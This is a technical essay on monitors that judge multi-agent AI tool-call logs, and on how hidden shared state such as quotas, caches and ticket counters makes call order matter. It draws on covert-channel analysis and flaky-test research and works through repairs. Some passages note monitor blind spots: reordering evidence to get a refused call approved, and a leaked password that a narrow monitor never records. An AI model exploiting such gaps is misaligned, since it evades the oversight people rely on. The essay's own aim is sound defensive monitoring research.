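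Even without hidden state, it is difficult to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. Jarmak reports a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. The study did not isolate failures caused by shared resources, so these figures don't measure how much harder hidden dependence makes attribution.

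An agent can also appear safe because its calls were refused for an unrelated reason. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of how the benchmark formatted its messages. The benchmark recorded an attack success rate of 0%, as if the agents had resisted every attack. Similarly, a monitor that counts only completed actions could rate an agent as safe when its harmful call failed because another agent had used up the quota.

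### Rules checked against the wrong prefix

A monitor that works during a run judges each proposed call against the prefix, the log up to that point. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes a monitor that condenses the prefix into a record of established facts, unmet obligations and resources used. In a shopping task, this monitor would keep a running total and block any purchase that would exceed the budget, even if the purchase was valid on its own. The essay does not test this design.

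The running total is correct only if the calls are in the right order. Suppose the agents share a $10 budget. Agent A sends its message as a $6 text alert, then cancels it for a full refund. Agent B's ticket opens a $7 support case. The declared footprints list the alert and the ticket but not the budget, so a program that merges the two agents' logs may put the cancellation and the ticket in either order.

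| Actual order | Running total | Merged log | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the alert | $6 | A sends the alert | $6 |
| A cancels the alert | $0 | B opens the case | $13 |
| B opens the case | $7 | A cancels the alert | $7 |

Both columns end at $7, but a monitor that reads the merged log will report that the agents exceeded their budget. The refund makes this error possible. If charges could only add to the total, the final total would also be the highest, and the order of the calls would affect only which one crossed the limit.

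Rules about order can go wrong in the same way. Barke and Murali describe a rule that an agent must release a resource before anyone acquires it again. An agent acquires the resource and delegates work on it to a sub-agent. Depending on how software logs the run, the first agent's release may appear before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. One of these logs satisfies the rule and the other breaks it, although both describe the same run.

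### Which rules depend on order

The rules in *AgentLTL* have exact definitions, so we can work out which of them a swap could affect. The framework gives every call a position in one total order, and a rule combines conditions such as these:

| Condition | What it requires | What a swap can change |
|---|---|---|
| `Called` | a tool appears in the log | nothing in a finished log |
| `CalledN` | a tool appears a given number of times | nothing in a finished log; during a run, which call reaches the limit |
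| `CalledWithResult` | a call returned a given result | the answer, if the calls depend on each other through results |
| `Before`, `InOrder` | tools appear in a given order | the answer, if the swap reverses calls that the rule names |
| `WithinSteps` | one tool follows another within k positions | the answer, if a call moves into or out of the gap |

`Called` checks only the tool's name, so B's refused attempt to create a ticket satisfies it. A rule that "B must create a ticket" would pass when no ticket exists, unless its author also checked the result. A `WithinSteps` rule can instead fail when it should pass, because an unrelated call between two others can break it even if that call commutes with both.

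To track a running total, a developer can write a custom condition that adds up amounts from the log. This condition is then as sensitive to refunds as Barke and Murali's monitor.

In *AgentLTL*'s benchmark, rules about order and call counts carry about 73% of the weight in the compliance score. The seven models passed 11–69% of the checks on overall sequence, compared with 86–98% of the checks on call counts. A log that records calls in the wrong order could therefore change such a score considerably. The benchmark does not measure the effect of hidden state, because its tools are simple arithmetic functions that share no state.

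### Why nothing signals the error

In all four examples, each call had valid arguments and a plausible result, so a monitor that checked the calls one at a time would find nothing wrong. The logs omitted the number sequence, the remaining quota and the shared budget, so nothing in them would lead a reader to question the independence relation.

A more detailed rule would not solve this, because *AgentLTL*'s language cannot express non-interference between parallel tool calls. Non-interference is a hyperproperty, so checking it requires comparing several runs. Checking whether two calls commute also requires comparing what happened in one order with what would have happened in the other, and a log records only the order that happened.

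Barke and Murali describe a related gap in a monitor that records only when an agent reads and sends email. If an agent reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a permitted reply, the monitor doesn't record the leak, so the agent seems to have followed the rule. The same kind of gap can also hide a conflict between two honest agents.

Language models used as monitors don't always abstain when they lack information. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that saw only a customer's goal and the agent's final answer. The prompt included a warning that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of failure, but the judge still had a false-alarm rate of 33%. This single experiment concerned missing steps, not missing shared state, but it suggests that a warning in the prompt may not be enough.

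### Experiments that change the order

In the closest experiment, Bounite and Iklassov tested seven gatekeeper models, and six often changed their decisions when the evidence was reordered. For those six, 71–86% of the proposals that a model did not allow under the standard order were allowed under at least one random order. Whoever assembles the evidence may therefore be able to get a refused call approved by changing its order. But the experiment did not reorder the turns of a conversation, since their order is part of their content.

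*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage an agent's log to test whether a judge still prefers the original. They include changing an argument, inserting an invented tool call and cutting the log short. None of them swaps two calls, and the reported measurements cover only text answers.

Other evaluation tools make assumptions about order without testing them on monitors. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) compares the sequence of tool names with an expected sequence. Its relaxed mode allows extra calls in between, but a log still fails if two expected calls are swapped, even when they are independent. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use images and tools, penalises a swap only if the calls are causally related. This is closer to what a reordering test needs, but the score depends on accurate dependency labels. If the labels omit a shared quota, the benchmark doesn't penalise swapping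 two calls that draw on it.

The four errors follow from how the tests and rules work, but how often they occur is unknown. No published experiment seems to have planted hidden shared state between some pairs of concurrent calls, swapped the order of concurrent calls in agents' logs, and measured how often monitors' verdicts changed.

### Counting the orderings of six calls

A developer could avoid all four errors by treating every pair of calls as dependent, but the reordering test would then have nothing to compare. Six calls have 6! = 720 possible orderings. Suppose three of them share a quota, so each depends on the other two. Those three can run in 6 orders, and each order forms a class. The other three calls can go anywhere, so each class contains 720 / 6 = 120 orderings.

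| Dependent calls | Classes | Orderings per class | Alternatives to compare with a given log |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 720 | 719 |
| one pair | 2 | 360 | 359 |
| three, through a quota | 6 | 120 | 119 |
| all six, through a log | 720 | 1 | 0 |

The table also shows the effect of a wrong independence relation. Suppose the developer believes that all six calls are independent, but three share a quota. The developer will then treat all 719 other orderings of a log as equivalent to it, although 600 of them belong to other classes. If the tester shuffles the whole log at random, about 83% of the comparisons will be between histories that aren't equivalent. If the tester swaps only one random pair of neighbours, 20% will be, because 3 of the 15 possible pairs are dependent. If only one dependent pair is marked as independent, half of all orderings still end up in the wrong class.

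The monitor may not need to distinguish all six of these classes. If each of the three calls uses 4 units and 10 are left, as in the earlier example, only the last of the three to run fails. The 720 orderings then have only three outcomes, one for each call that might fail, with 240 orderings each. If the monitor only has to count failed calls, the count is one in all 720 orderings.

### Equivalent for which question?

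The strongest objection to monitoring for hidden dependence is that most of it is harmless. Almost every call adds to a counter, takes some time and leaves a log entry. A monitor that flagged all these effects would raise alarms about ordinary scheduling, and its users would soon stop reading them. Real conflicts may also be rare, as they were in the archived runs that Chen and colleagues examined. On this view, a monitor should ignore hidden state and accept an occasional mistake.

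The objection is right about most differences, but whether a difference is harmless depends on what the monitor has to decide. Two orderings are equivalent for a given question if no difference between them affects the answer. Bounite and Iklassov take this approach to their evidence packets.

In their results, Llama-3.1-8B fell for 38.1% of attacks when averaged over random tool orders, and 48.2% when the attacker's tool came first. The average is the right figure if nobody controls the order. If the attacker can choose where its tool appears, 48.2% is the relevant figure, and the order is part of what the evaluator is testing.

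The definition would be circular if the tester had to know the correct verdict on both logs before deciding whether they were equivalent. The tester can avoid this by listing the facts that the question depends on. Write F(h) for those facts in a complete history h, which includes results, the final state and what observers learned. Then h₁ and h₂ are equivalent for the question if

F(h₁) = F(h₂).

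A monitor for that question should give both histories the same verdict, whatever the correct verdict is. The tester must compare complete histories because a difference that seems irrelevant after two calls may affect a third call, as with `close_ticket(102)`.

When calls share a cache, agent A gets a page immediately if another call has already cached it, but has to wait if A's call runs first. If the page has not changed, the two orders are equivalent for a monitor deciding whether A was allowed to read it, but not for one deciding whether A could have met a deadline that falls between A's two possible finishing times. If the page has changed at its source, the orders also differ for a monitor judging whether A acted on current information.

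The quota is 10 units, and the message needs 6 and the ticket 7, so only the call that goes first succeeds. The two orders are equivalent for a monitor that checks whether the agents stayed within the quota, or whether either agent requested something it had no permission to do. They differ for a monitor that checks whether ops received the incident message, because the message fails when the ticket goes first. A developer who ignored all quota effects would get the first two checks right and the third wrong.

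The announcement and the trade produce the reverse problem, because at a fixed price they commute. Their order makes no difference to a monitor that checks how many shares the firm owns or how much it paid, but it does matter for one that checks whether the firm traded before its news was public. A test based only on commutation would allow the two calls to be swapped and penalise the second monitor for flagging the breach.

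The list of relevant facts can be incomplete, just as a declared footprint can. But it is usually shorter, and the rule's author can check it more easily because, unlike a tool author, they don't have to anticipate every use of the tool. The approach works less well for a language model with a broad instruction such as "look for misconduct", because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. The tester can divide the instruction into narrower questions and test each with its own set of permitted swaps, but has no basis for treating two orderings as equivalent for anything those questions leave out.

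## Finding undeclared dependence and correcting the independence relation

A log doesn't show an undeclared dependence, so a developer has to look for it in other ways, such as listing what each tool reads or modifies, running pairs of calls in both orders, or comparing many past runs of the same task. The developer can then correct the independence relation or change the system so that the calls no longer affect each other.

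### A matrix of operations and resources

Lampson listed covert channels as he thought of them. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a more systematic search. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. An R means the operation references the attribute, so the operation's behaviour may depend on it, and an M means the operation modifies the attribute. The rows list attributes instead of whole resources because one process may learn only whether a file is locked, while another may learn only the same file's size.

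This matrix covers the running example, with `get_ticket` added. Suppose lookups don't use the shared quota. The matrix leaves out the member list and project settings because none of these calls changes them.

| Attribute | `post_message` | `create_ticket` | `get_ticket` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the ops channel | M | | |
| Tickets in the billing project | | M | R |
| Next ticket number | (R) | R, M | (R) |
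| Register of ticket numbers | | M | R |
| Remaining quota | R, M | R, M | (R) |
| Audit log | M | M | M |

The entries in brackets come from a further step, which Kemmerer calls the transitive closure. If one operation references an attribute that another modifies, the first may indirectly depend on everything the second references. Here, `get_ticket` reads the billing tickets, `create_ticket` adds to them, and a creation succeeds only if the quota allows it. `get_ticket` therefore gets an R in the quota row, even though lookups don't use any quota. This indirect dependence is real, because Agent A's message may use up the quota, so that B's creation fails and a later lookup finds nothing.

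The same step gives `post_message` an R for the next ticket number, because the message depends on the quota and `create_ticket` changes the quota. This dependence is spurious, since creating a ticket uses the same amount of quota whatever its number. The closure produces many such entries, and the analyst has to check each one.

Kemmerer then discards every row that doesn't contain both an R and an M, because a leak needs a sender who changes something and a receiver who can detect it. That would remove the row for the audit log, which every call writes and no call reads. A developer who cares about order should keep that row, since a person may read the log or somebody may later add a tool that searches it.

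The completed matrix shows that `post_message` and `create_ticket` both modify the quota and the log, which their declared footprints left out.

The matrix is only as complete as the description it is built from. Kemmerer built one matrix for a small file system from an English description and another from a formal specification, and the English version lacked an attribute that the specification contained. He warns that some channels appear only in the program itself. For example, a list of a file's current readers may have no limit in the description but a maximum size in memory, so one process can fill it and cause another's request to fail. Quotas work the same way, and a tool author usually has the provider's documentation but not its code. The method also assumes each operation finishes before the next begins, so it wouldn't find the problem in Khan's test, where three agents checked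 one budget at the same moment.

Sources disagree about whether the method can find timing channels. The University of Texas at Austin lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels* limit it to storage channels. Kemmerer finds a timing channel in his example, but he first adds a row for a clock and a column for an operation that gives up the processor. He then has to work out how one process could delay another and how the second would measure the delay. The matrix can help a developer notice that two calls share a clock, but it doesn't show how long a delay must be to change a result.

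When choosing rows, a developer can start with whatever a service allocates on demand. A recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration in which one process sent text to another through page faults, which occur when a program needs data that isn't in main memory. Processor demand or disk cache loading would also have worked. The writer concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel.

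### Running both orders

A swap test examines a pair of calls directly:

1. Save a snapshot of the system.
2. Run x and then y, and record both results and the final state.
3. Restore the snapshot and run y and then x.
4. Compare the results and the final states.

The test doesn't require declared footprints, so it can reveal a dependence nobody suspected. If the tester creates an ops ticket and a billing ticket in both orders and includes the central register in the comparison, they will see numbers 101 and 102 swap. If they leave out the register and the tool returns only "done", the two runs will look identical. The test also can't detect a dependence through an outside observer, as with the announcement and the share purchase.

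State outside the snapshot can also make order seem to matter when it doesn't. A tester can restore their own database but not the allowance that an outside provider keeps. Suppose the integration account has 20 units, the message uses 6 and the ticket uses 7. With the message first, both calls succeed and leave 7 units. The tester then restores the database and runs the ticket first, but the account now starts at 7, so the ticket succeeds and the message fails. The tester may conclude that order matters, although both calls would succeed in either order if the account started at 20.

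A control run exposes this mistake. If the tester restores the snapshot and repeats the *first* order, the message succeeds and the ticket fails, unlike before. Since the order is the same, something outside the snapshot must have changed.

Many dependences show up in only a few states. Let p be the fraction of starting states in which the two orders differ. If the tester picks n starting states independently, the chance of finding the dependence is

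1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the order of two calls matters in 1% of states, the chance of seeing a difference is about 63% after 100 trials and 95% after 300. A 95% chance generally takes about 3/p trials, where p is the fraction of states in which order matters, so a dependence that appears in one state out of a thousand needs about 3,000. After 300 trials without a difference, we still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that order matters in just under 1% of states. A company that runs the pair 10,000 times a day could then have nearly 100 runs a day in which order matters.

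The formula applies only if the tester draws starting states from those that occur in real use. A test account that always begins with a full allowance has p = 0, so no number of trials will reveal the quota.

A tester who can set the state needs far fewer trials. If a quota doesn't refill and refused calls don't use any of it, one trial is enough when the account holds exactly as many units as the larger call needs. With 7 units, the ticket leaves none for the message, and the message leaves only 1 for the ticket, so whichever call runs second is refused. Any two calls that both use the quota will show their dependence when it is set this way. But the tester has to know that the quota exists and be able to set it, so it helps to draw up a matrix first.

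Testing every pair among 20 tools means testing 210 pairs, counting each tool paired with itself. Running each pair 300 times in each order takes 126,000 runs. Many calls, such as payments and emails, can't safely be made that often against a real service. Chen and colleagues could try all 720 orders of their six agents' moves because the moves were scripted and the grid was simulated. A simulated ticket tracker would also allow many test runs, but it contains only the shared state that its author remembered to include.

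### Tests that fail when someone reorders them

Software developers also assume independence when they test programs. A test suite is a list of short programs, each of which checks one behaviour and passes or fails. Tools that reorder a suite to find faults sooner rely on no test affecting another's result. *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 31 papers on such reordering and found that 27 explicitly or implicitly assumed that tests were independent.

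The team searched five issue-tracking systems and found 96 tests whose results depended on what ran before them. At least 61% involved a static variable, which keeps its value from one test to the next because the tests run in one process. Databases accounted for 10% and files for 4%, and the remaining reports gave no clear cause.

Of the 96 tests, 94 caused false alarms, in which a test failed after reordering although the program was correct. In one case, Eclipse's developers spent more than a month on a bug report before they realised that it came from running the tests in a different order. The other two tests hid a real fault that remained in an Apache library for more than three years. The library failed to set a variable at the start, but earlier tests happened to set it, so both tests passed in the usual order.

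In a second study, Zhang and colleagues looked for dependent tests in four Java programs with 4,176 human-written tests between them.

| Method | Dependent tests found |
|---|---|
| Reverse the usual order once | 21 |
| 10 random orders | 21 |
| 100 random orders | 24 |
| 1,000 random orders | 29 |
| Run each test alone | 23 |

Of the 29 dependent tests, 27 were previously unknown. The share of dependent tests ranged from 18 of 75 in one program to 6 of 3,875 in another. Ten random orders were enough to find all 18 in the smaller suite, but in the larger one, 100 orders found one dependent test and 1,000 found six. The formula for swap tests predicts this pattern if some dependences appear in most orders and others in very few.

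In the issue reports, one or two tests were enough to reproduce at least 82% of the dependences, so it makes sense to start with pairs. But four of the six dependent tests in the larger suite failed only after a particular sequence involving three tests. Running every ordered pair in that suite would have taken about 58 days and missed those four.

The team saved time by recording which static variables and files each test read and wrote, then skipping combinations in which no test read anything an earlier one had written. This is close to a conflict test with measured footprints. The method made searching pairs about ten times faster, but missed one dependent test in an automatically generated suite because the software didn't track variables in code that the program loaded while running.

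The team also told the software to ignore 39 variables that they judged harmless. Their paper gives logging and counting as examples of what a user might exclude. These exclusions make sense for unit tests, but a quota is also a counter, and a developer who did the same with agents' tools could exclude the state that makes two calls depend on each other.

When Zhang and colleagues reordered the human-written suites with five standard methods, each method changed the results of 11 to 17 tests. Any tool that assumed the tests were independent would have reported failures caused by the new order. A monitor's reordering test has the same weakness if its independence relation is wrong.

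Later work treats order dependence as one cause of flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) cites a study of 876,186 Python tests in which order dependence accounted for 59% of the flaky tests. Concurrency plays a larger part in Java than in Python.

*Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) gives standard names for the tests involved in order-dependent failures. A *polluter* changes shared state and makes a later *victim* fail, unless a *cleaner* runs between them and resets the state. A *brittle* test passes only if a *state setter* has run first.

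These terms also apply to agents' calls. A message that uses up the quota is a polluter, and the ticket refused as a result is its victim. A call that tops up the quota is a cleaner, so any random order that puts it between the message and the ticket hides the dependence. An agent whose long prompt fits its budget only when the prompt is cached is brittle, and the agent that fills the cache is its state setter.

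Simulated services can share state too. *JS-TOD* (Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shuffles JavaScript tests, with ten reorderings and ten reruns by default. The main causes of order dependence found with it were shared files and shared state in mocks, the stand-ins that tests use for real components. A developer who runs swap tests against a simulated tracker should therefore check that the simulator resets completely between runs.

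Random reordering may miss many known dependences. Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, tried to reproduce known flaky tests in Java. When they didn't know which other test was responsible, they ran the suite in 20 random orders, then repeated a passing and a failing order five times each to confirm the cause. From an existing collection, they reproduced 122 order-dependent tests but failed to reproduce another 157. They suggest that their runs may not have included an order that triggers the failure. This is plausible, because a test that fails in 3.4% of orders has an even chance of passing in all 20. But differences between the original environment and the rebuilt one may explain why some of these tests weren't reproduced.

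Rafi and colleagues exposed time-dependent failures more reliably by adding a pause. One test compares two outputs that each contain the date and time to the nearest second, and it fails only if the clock reaches a new second between them. The failure is intermittent, but a two-second pause between the outputs makes it happen every time. Someone testing agents could likewise delay a call until after its credential or cached page has expired, instead of waiting for a call that happens to be slow enough.

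Much of this experience should carry over to agents. Running the suite in its usual order could not have identified any of the 96 tests that Zhang and colleagues collected, and a log of agents' calls also contains only one order. Quotas and expiry times probably produce the same mixture of common and very rare dependences. The rates don't carry over, because they describe tests that mostly shared variables inside one process. A programmer can clear those variables by starting a new process, but can't reset a provider's quota. A test also has a clear pass or fail result, whereas a tool may return "done" in both orders but leave different states.

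### Learning the order from past runs

Li and colleagues infer dependences from logs of different language models doing the same task, as in the earlier cloud example. They look for partial orders that explain the logs well. Their method assumes that at each step an agent chooses from the frontier, the set of actions whose prerequisites are complete, and usually prefers actions that more of the remaining work depends on. It also allows a small probability that the agent errs and takes any remaining action next.

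In the cloud example, once the private network exists, the frontier contains the switch and the security group. If the agent creates the switch next, that step fits the correct partial order well, but if it starts the machines next, the step fits only as an error. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the steps in a log to measure how well a proposed order explains it.

There are too many partial orders to try them all, so the program samples them at random, favoring those that explain the logs better. It then keeps each dependency that appears in at least a third of the sampled orders. The threshold is low because a missing dependency does more harm than an unnecessary one. In a workflow with 48 true dependencies, the method missed 4 and added 20 that weren't needed.

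To learn that two actions can go in either order, the program needs logs with each of them first. In the cloud tasks, raising the share of such pairs seen in both orders from 80% to 90% improved the average accuracy score from 0.41 to 0.87. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missing and unnecessary dependencies.)

But a quota that rarely runs out produces the same evidence of independence. Suppose the company's account has room for both the message and the ticket in 99 runs out of 100. The logs will include successful runs in both orders, so the method will treat their order as irrelevant. In the remaining run, one call fails. Li and colleagues use only successful runs, so they exclude the one log that could reveal the dependence. Collecting more logs then makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

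A small collection of logs might not include any failed runs. Li and colleagues had 54 logs from language models across six cloud tasks. If a quota ran out in 1% of runs, there would be a 58% chance that none of the 54 logs showed it.

Including failed runs would only partly help, because a partial order can't express a quota. It can require the message before the ticket or the ticket before the message, or leave them unordered. When the quota has room for only one call, either may go first, but the order determines which one succeeds. Li and colleagues leave such limits to the program that carries out the plan, which may run unordered actions in parallel "subject to tool and rate constraints".

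The method is more useful for dependences that hold in every run, such as a rule that needs its security group to exist first. A developer can also use the logs to check declared footprints. If two calls with separate footprints always appear in the same order across many runs by different models, one of them may depend on something that its author forgot to list. The order may instead come from a habit the models share, so the developer should then run a swap test.

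### What each repair costs

Once a developer has found the shared resource, they can correct the independence relation, record more about each call, or stop the calls from sharing the resource.

| Repair | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name the resource in every footprint that uses it | every pair of calls on the account becomes dependent | resources that nobody has identified |
| Widen uncertain scopes | agents wait more, and fewer swaps remain to test | resources outside the wider scope |
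| Allow a swap only if enough quota was left | the developer needs the level and the cost of each call | unrecorded use and undisclosed limits |
| Record quota, cache status and time with each call | logs grow, and a swapped log needs new values | anything the service doesn't report |
| Give each agent its own key, budget, cache or clock | unused budgets, repeated cache misses, slower tests | limits that apply to the whole organisation |

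Naming the resource is the simplest repair, but it rules out many harmless swaps. If six calls all use one quota, naming it reduces the number of equivalent orderings from 720 to one, even when the quota could cover all six calls many times over. This may be acceptable when few calls share the resource, as with the ticket number sequence.

A wider scope is safer when the tool's author isn't sure what a call touches, as the Atomix tests with faulty scopes showed. But it helps only if it includes the resource the author missed. Expanding the scope of `create_ticket` from the billing project to the whole tracker would cover the number sequence, but not a quota that the tracker shares with the chat service.

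Recording extra information gives the developer the data to change the independence relation, but doesn't change it automatically. It also complicates reordering tests, because the recorded values depend on the order of the calls. If the message ran with 40 units left and the ticket with 34, and a tester swaps their log lines without changing the numbers, the log will show the allowance rising from 34 to 40, which a monitor could reasonably flag. The tester has to recalculate the values or remove them from both versions.

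Separating the agents prevents the dependence, but only if the separation covers the resource they share. Separate API keys don't help if the provider limits the whole organisation, as Anthropic does. Separate budgets stop one agent from spending the other's money, but one agent may run out while the other has money left. Reserving money through escrow reduces this waste. Separate cooldown records stop one tenant's rate-limit errors from blocking another. Separate prompt caches would nearly double what the two agents in the earlier Claude Opus 5 example pay for their shared instructions.

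A simulated clock can give a call the same time whichever order the calls run in, which makes swap tests easier to interpret. It works only for tools that take the time from the test environment, because an outside service uses its own clock.

Zhang and colleagues found that completely separating software tests by running each in its own process made the suites 10 to 138 times slower. This figure is a poor guide to the slowdown for agents, whose calls usually take much longer than a unit test, but it helps explain why programmers share state.

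Developers often chose easier repairs. Of the 96 dependent tests in the issue reports, they changed code or settings for 38, and in 28 of those cases they specified the order in which the tests should run. For another 49, they added a comment documenting the dependence, and they did nothing about the remaining 9. A company could also make its agents always post the message before creating the ticket. This makes the outcome more predictable but prevents the two calls from running in parallel, and a monitor's developer still can't treat the reverse order as equivalent.

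### One repair from start to finish

Suppose the developer fills in the matrix and finds that `post_message` and `create_ticket` share the integration account. A swap test with exactly 7 units of quota left confirms that only the call that runs first succeeds. The company wants to keep as many harmless swaps as possible, so it makes independence depend on the remaining quota.

Next, the developer changes the logging software to record the account's level before each call and the number of units each call needs. The level comes from the provider's response headers. Let L be the level before the first call, a and b the units that the two calls need, and u the units that anyone else uses between them. If nothing refills the account in the meantime, both calls succeed in either order when

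L ≥ a + b + u.

The developer allows a swap only if this condition holds. Here are three runs, all with the message first:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level before the message | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Message needs 6 units | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Others use | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Level before the ticket | 34 | 4 | 5 |
| Ticket needs 7 units | succeeds | refused | refused |
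| Level needed for a swap | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| Swap allowed | yes | no | no |

On Wednesday, the account started with enough units for both calls, but a colleague used 4 before the ticket. If the ticket had gone first, it would have left 8 units, and the colleague would have reduced them to 4, too few for the message. A rule that compared the starting level only with the units the two agents' calls needed would have wrongly allowed the swap.

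For Monday's run, the tester creates a second log with the ticket at level 40 and the message at level 33, and submits both logs to the monitor. For Tuesday and Wednesday, the tester keeps the original order. If a response has no header and the level is unknown, the tester treats the calls as dependent.

Suppose the company's logs contain 100 such pairs, and the quota was too low for a swap in 5 of them. Naming the quota in both footprints would forbid all 100 swaps. The new rule forbids only those 5, so a monitor that judges every log correctly can pass all 95 remaining comparisons. Under the old rule, which allowed all 100 swaps, the same monitor would lose 5 points for correct judgments.

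The company has to maintain the logging software and keep the list of how much of the limit each call uses up to date. If the provider also applies an undisclosed limit, as GitHub does, the recorded level may show room for both calls when there was none.

The rule also covers only the quota. If the monitor has to check whether ops heard about the incident before the billing department did, the tester must keep Monday's calls in their original order, no matter how many units were left.
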